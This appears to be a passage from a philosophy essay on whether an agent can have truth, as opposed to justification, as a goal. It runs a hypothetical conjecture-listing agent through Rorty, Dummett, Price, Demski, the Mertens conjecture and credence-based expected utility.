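Rorty (1998), in *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?*, starts from the pragmatist maxim that whatever makes no difference to practice should make no difference to philosophy. Someone who doubts one of her beliefs can only look for reasons for and against it. "I cannot bypass justification and confine my attention to truth," Rorty writes. He thinks a belief is justified if it meets the standards of some audience. As Knowles (2026) explains, Rorty did not try to reduce truth to justification. He accepted that a justified belief can be false, but denied that truth is a goal of inquiry. His argument has five steps:

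1. Two goals differ only if an agent would act differently depending on which one it pursued.
2. An agent can't compare its beliefs with the truth directly. It can only ask whether they are justified.
3. An agent that wants true beliefs therefore does exactly what it would do if it wanted justified ones.
4. "True" doesn't name a further property that the agent could be after. To call it true that snow is white is only to say that snow is white.
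5. So justification is the only goal left.

Chase Wrenn's *Pragmatism, Truth, and Inquiry* (2005) shows why Rorty needs the fourth step. An ancient archer might want both to hit the bull's-eye and to please the goddess Diana. If Diana exists and only bull's-eyes please her, the archer has two goals, even though he would shoot the same way for either. Rorty can say the archer has only one goal because there is no Diana to please, and Rorty thinks truth is like Diana in this respect.

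The fourth step does little harm to the conjecture agent's goal. Wanting Pólya's conjecture on the list only if it is true means wanting it there only if L(x) is never positive for x ≥ 2, which is a condition on numbers that doesn't mention truth. Wrenn similarly says that someone aims at truth if she tries to believe a thing only if it is so, which requires no theory of what truth is. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the two goals lead to the same actions.

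In *Truth Rehabilitated* (2000), Donald Davidson also denied that truth is a goal, although he thought that nobody could have beliefs without the idea of objective truth. He argued that truth isn't visible as a target and that we can't recognize it when we reach it. On his view, pursuing truth can at most mean gathering evidence and checking calculations to become more confident in our beliefs.

Larry Laudan's *Science and Values* (1984) asks whether it is rational to have goals whose attainment can't be checked. He calls a goal utopian if nobody could reach it, if its supporters can't say clearly what it is, or if they can't tell when they have reached it. The goal of finding true theories is utopian for the last reason, and Laudan thinks scientists can't rationally plan their work around such a goal. If he is right, a scientist who wants true theories should give up that goal. But people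 can have irrational goals, so his argument doesn't show that she never had it.

His standard may also be too strict. *Goal Rationality in Science and Technology* (Olsson 2014) applies a theory of goal-setting from management research to science. Under this theory, it counts against a goal if people can't know they have reached it, as when a government wants to reduce a pollutant to a level far below what instruments can measure. But it counts in favor of a goal if people can tell they are getting closer, or if the goal makes them try harder. Swedish transport policy, for example, has the long-term goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in traffic. The conjecture agent can only partly measure its progress, because it knows how many false entries it has removed but not how many remain.

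### Dummett on grasping a condition

Another objection is that an agent can't want a condition it doesn't grasp. Michael Dummett argued in *What Is a Theory of Meaning? (II)* (1976) that people who understand a sentence must be able to show this in how they use it. Someone can show that she knows what it would take for 341 to be prime by looking for its factors. For a statement about all whole numbers, there may be no calculation that is sure to give an answer. She can still accept a proof or a counterexample, but Dummett thought nothing she does could show that she grasps a condition that might hold even though nobody could ever recognize it. He concluded that understanding such a statement means being able to recognize a proof of it.

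If this is right, the conjecture agent can want entries that have proofs, but not entries that are true whether or not anyone could prove them. This still doesn't make its goal a list of conjectures that survive a search through a million numbers, because surviving that search doesn't prove that a conjecture holds for all numbers. An agent that wants provable entries would remove Pólya's conjecture when it saw the refutation.

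John McDowell replied in the late 1970s that people can show they grasp a condition in the cases where they can recognize it. Someone who understands "he is in pain" can show it when a man is obviously in pain, though the man could also be in pain and hide it. Likewise, an agent that drops conjectures when it finds counterexamples, whether at 341 or at 906,150,257, shows that it knows what a counterexample is. We could then say that it wants conjectures with no counterexamples, not even ones too large for it to find. This reply is weakest where it moves from the cases an agent can recognize to all the others, a step that Kripke's argument about addition also calls into question.

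### What a truth-seeker does differently

Wrenn holds that pursuing truth differs in practice from pursuing justification. Suppose Homer believes that Bart has been arrested. Marge has to ask about Homer's reasons to decide whether his belief is justified, but she has to find out what happened to Bart to decide whether it is true. For her own beliefs, the difference is in her attitude to the standards she uses. If she wants only to satisfy her community's standards, she can stop once she has applied them, but if she wants the truth, she also has reason to ask whether beliefs that met those standards in the past have held up.

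Similarly, a conjecture agent that wanted truth would have a reason to search further if it learned that many conjectures that had survived past searches were false.

Olsson (2015), in *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*, finds a different mistake in the argument. He takes Rorty to assume that if we can't tell two goals apart once we have reached one of them, it is more rational to adopt the one that gives clearer directions. Olsson's counterexample to a similar principle is an imperfect meter that indicates whether the air contains too much of a pollutant. One could aim just to use the meter, or to use it and find out correctly whether the air is safe. Someone who has achieved the first goal can't tell whether she has also achieved the second. But Olsson thinks the second may still be better to adopt, because it inspires more effort.

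That is a claim about psychology, and Olsson supports it mainly by observing that many people put great effort into finding the truth. His example also supports the stronger point that two goals can feel the same once people reach them but lead to different actions beforehand. Someone who wants to know whether the air is safe has a reason to repair a meter that misfires, while someone who only wants to use the meter doesn't.

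Rorty has a better reply if he doesn't tie justification to a fixed standard. He says that without a metaphysical picture of truth, wanting the truth can only mean hoping to justify our beliefs "to as many and as large audiences as possible". An agent with this hope would also search further and listen to Haselgrove, because a better-informed audience would expect it to.

How close wanting justification comes to wanting truth depends on which audiences count. Suppose someone privately offers the agent a sealed envelope that may contain a refutation of an entry on its list, and nobody else will ever know about it. An agent that wants truth has a reason to open the envelope, while one that wants only to justify its list to the people it will actually meet has a reason to leave it sealed. Rorty can also count every better-informed audience that might exist, including one that has read the refutation,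 but then the agent has to care about evidence that no actual person will ever use against it. The two goals then lead to the same behavior in practice, because justification has become almost as demanding as truth.

Wrenn accepts that the practical difference may disappear if justification requires standards that really are adequate. But he thinks this makes truth a goal rather than ruling it out, because nobody can care whether a belief would survive all better-informed scrutiny without caring whether things are as the belief describes them. Rorty objects that such a goal retreats as we approach it. Wrenn answers that an engineer can try to design the most efficient refrigerator possible, even if she could never know that she had succeeded. At worst, she might keep working after reaching her goal.

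### Disagreement as a difference in practice

The philosopher Huw Price argued in *Truth as Convenient Friction* (2003) that the difference between truth and justification appears mainly in how people treat disagreement. He imagined speakers who criticize each other for being insincere, or for lacking good grounds by their own standards, but never simply for being wrong. When two of them hold opposite opinions, neither sees a reason to change anything, just as two diners can order different dishes without quarreling. In *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg* (2026), Price repeats his conclusion that without a norm of truth, conversation would be "a mere roll call of individual opinion".

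Suppose one conjecture agent searches for counterexamples up to one million and another up to one billion. The first lists Pólya's conjecture, and the second doesn't. If each agent wants only conjectures that survive its own search, both lists are correct and neither agent has anything to learn from the other. If both want true conjectures, at least one has made a mistake, and both have a reason to compare their evidence.

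Two agents that wanted only to agree would also have a reason to remove the conflict. But they could do so by tossing a coin, or by both listing the conjecture, and neither solution would satisfy an agent that wants truth.

This answers the claim that truth makes no difference to practice, but it shows less about a single agent's final goal. Price describes the sense of common purpose behind such a norm as automatic and unconscious, so speakers could follow the norm without having truth as a goal. They might argue about who is right because everyone around them does.

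### A refutation without a counterexample

The Mertens conjecture shows how an agent can respond to evidence about a number that it will never see. The function μ(n) is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise, it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. M(x) is the sum of μ(n) for all n from 1 to x, and is similar to the sum in Pólya's conjecture. In 1897, Franz Mertens conjectured that M(x) lies between −√x and √x when x is greater than 1.

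For x = 10, M(x) is −1 and √x is about 3.2. For x = 1,000,000, M(x) is 212 and √x is 1,000. The conjecture agent would therefore put the Mertens conjecture on its list.

Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985. The ratio M(x)/√x behaves roughly like a sum of waves, one for each zero of the Riemann zeta function. Odlyzko and te Riele used a computer to show that enough of the largest waves must sometimes come close to their peaks together. They proved that the ratio rises above 1.06 and falls below −1.009, but they did not find an explicit counterexample (Hurst 2016, *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*). With the same techniques and modern hardware, Hurst improved the figures to 1.826 and −1.837. He also computed M(x) for every x up to 10¹⁶ and found no counterexample.

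*On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (Kim and Nguyen, 2025) gives the best upper bound on the first counterexample, about exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹). That number has about 8.5 quintillion digits, so a machine that printed a billion digits a second would need about 270 years to print it. The bound is still far below exp(5.15 × 10²³), an earlier estimate by Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune.

The exact number is unlikely to be found. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) calls attempts to pinpoint the first counterexample currently futile because of what would follow if the conjecture held up to exp(10¹⁹), which is not far below the bound on this scale. This would imply that the zeta function has no simple zeros of a certain kind up to height exp(10¹⁶), which would be a very strong result.

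A 1985 proof showed that the Mertens conjecture is false, but no one has found a counterexample. An agent that wants true conjectures and can follow the proof should remove this one from its list. An agent that wants conjectures that survive the search, or that have no known counterexample, should keep it. In principle, a search up to Kim and Nguyen's bound would find a counterexample, but no agent could carry it out. An observer can still distinguish the goal of truth from the other two, because the agent can learn that a counterexample exists without being able to find one.

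### Acting on credences

To maximize expected utility, an agent needs only to assign probabilities (credences) to success and failure, and it does not have to recognize success. The argument that an agent can pursue only what it can check assumes that the agent must recognize success.

Suppose again that the agent values a true entry at 1 and a false one at −9, and has a credence of 0.95 that a given survivor is true. Listing it has an expected utility of 0.5. Now suppose that the agent could first extend its search to one billion, and that 40 percent of false survivors have a counterexample in that range. The longer search then has a 2 percent chance of finding one (0.05 × 0.4), in which case the agent leaves the conjecture off. Otherwise it lists the conjecture, which is false in the remaining 3 percent of cases. Its expected utility is

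0.95 × 1 − 0.03 × 9 = 0.68.

The longer search is therefore worth up to 0.18 to the agent. If it finds nothing, the agent's credence rises only from 0.95 to about 0.97 and never has to reach 1. The longer search would be worth nothing to an agent that wants survival up to one million.

The same method works for the Mertens conjecture if the agent can't follow the proof and only hears that mathematicians have published one. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance of such a report if a conjecture is false, and a 1 percent chance if it is true, since published proofs are sometimes wrong. By Bayes' rule, its credence in the conjecture falls to

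(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.28.

The expected utility of keeping the entry is now 0.28 − 0.72 × 9, or about −6.2, so the agent strikes it.

These calculations depart from standard probability theory in one respect. The standard theory gives a conjecture about whole numbers a probability of 1 or 0, because the conjecture is either true in every possible situation or false in every one. An agent with limited time needs credences that it can adjust as it calculates. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a procedure that produces such credences but is far too slow for practical use.

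### Preferences without a computable utility function

A related worry is that if an agent's preferences are a utility function, which assigns a number to every complete possible world, the agent must be able to compute that function. No program can compute a function that gives 1 for every true entry and −9 for every false one, because the program would have to decide every conjecture.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues against this picture in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He calls it reductive utility, and thinks that we can reject it and keep expected utility theory. His alternative uses a version of the theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns utilities to events it can think about, such as "this entry is false", and not to complete worlds. The utilities have to fit together with the agent's credences. If A and B can't both happen,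 then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For a listed survivor, let A be the event that the entry is true and B the event that it is false. The formula gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.5, as before. The agent needs a credence and a utility for each event, but it doesn't need a program that determines whether the entry is true.

One of Demski's examples comes from a puzzle called the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a certain button, no matter when. A program that reads the history of the world day by day can confirm that someone has pressed it, but can never confirm that nobody will. The conjecture agent has the opposite problem, since it can discover failure but can't confirm success. It is easy to understand what each agent wants.

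Such preferences can leave the agent without a best plan. Suppose pressing the button on day n is worth 1 − 1/n, and never pressing it is worth 0. Waiting one more day is then always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. A conjecture agent that cared only about accuracy could have the same problem if it kept searching a little longer before every entry. It would need a deadline or a penalty for the time it used. This makes the goal hard to pursue well, but it doesn't show that the agent can't have the goal.

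### What evidence can reach the agent

How the difference between truth and a surrogate can show in behavior depends on the evidence available to the agent:

| What the agent can learn | Example | How an agent that wants truth responds |
|---|---|---|
| It can meet a separating case | Pólya's conjecture, once someone supplies Tanaka's number | It checks the number and strikes the entry |
| It can get only indirect evidence that such a case exists | The Mertens conjecture, after the proof of 1985 | It lowers its credence and strikes the entry |
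| No possible evidence bears on the difference | A conjecture without decisive instances, proofs or other evidence | It has nothing to respond to |

A conjecture's row can change over time. Pólya's conjecture was in the second row from 1958, when Haselgrove refuted it, until Lehman found a counterexample. The row also depends on the agent. The conjecture agent as first described can only run its search, so it is in the last row even for Pólya's conjecture. We could give that agent a new input or teach it to follow proofs, but no such improvement would help in a true case of the last kind.

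The twin prime conjecture comes close to such a case. It claims that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. There are 8,169 such pairs below one million, but finding another doesn't confirm the conjecture, because that pair might be the last. A long stretch without any doesn't refute it either, because the next pair might lie further on.

Indirect evidence can still bear on the twin prime conjecture. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, which is a step toward the conjecture. To exclude such evidence, suppose that a conjecture of this form has neither a proof nor a disproof, and that nothing else anyone could learn would make it more or less likely. Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s makes this supposition less strange. It showed that any consistent system for arithmetic whose axioms a program can list leaves some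 statements undecided, although a stronger system may prove them.

Even here, an agent that wants true conjectures might behave differently from one that wants conjectures that would pass every check anyone could make. If the first agent had a credence of 0.85 in the conjecture, it would leave the conjecture off its list, while the second would include it. But an observer could explain the omission equally well by supposing that the first agent dislikes conjectures without decisive instances. If the first agent's credence was above 0.9, both agents would list the conjecture and nothing could ever change their minds.

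### When nothing could tell the goals apart

Dennett and Davidson would both say that no further fact settles whether this agent wants true conjectures or only conjectures that pass every possible check.

The counterfactual account is hard to apply here, because the agent can never learn that the surrogate differs from the truth. A defender could imagine an oracle, a device that correctly answers any question about whole numbers, and ask what the agent would do if the oracle's answer was that the conjecture is false. But the agent would need a reason to believe the oracle. If the agent could come to trust it by checking some of its other answers, its answer about the conjecture would be indirect evidence, and the example would be like the Mertens conjecture. If nothing could justify that trust, the agent's response would not show what it wanted.

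On the representational account, an agent with the uncheckable goal can still differ from one with only the substitute. Suppose one agent's stored goal combines states for "every", "some" and "larger", which it also uses to think about simpler matters. Together, these states might represent the condition that for every pair of twin primes there is a larger pair. Another agent might store only the condition that no check has failed. The two agents then have different internal structures, even if they never act differently. But this doesn't settle what the structures represent, because Kripke's argument applies to "every" as well as to "plus".

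Theories based on selection disagree about such a case. Neander's theory again rules out truth, because nothing in the agent responds to it. Millikan's theory may allow it. Whether this conjecture is true never affected which designs the engineers kept, but the truth of other entries may have. If the engineers kept the agent because those entries were true, its state M may mean "true" wherever it occurs. However, no test could have distinguished being true from passing every possible check, so the engineers could not have selected for the first rather than the second.

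On the reflective account, the agent could consider both goals and say that it would rather have a true list than one that nobody could ever fault. But the account requires full information, which would include whether the conjecture is true, and by assumption nobody can find that out. A defender could rely instead on what the agent endorses now, without this information. Dummett would then ask what shows that the agent means more by "true" than "beyond any possible refutation", and the agent could answer only with more words and actions that fit both meanings.
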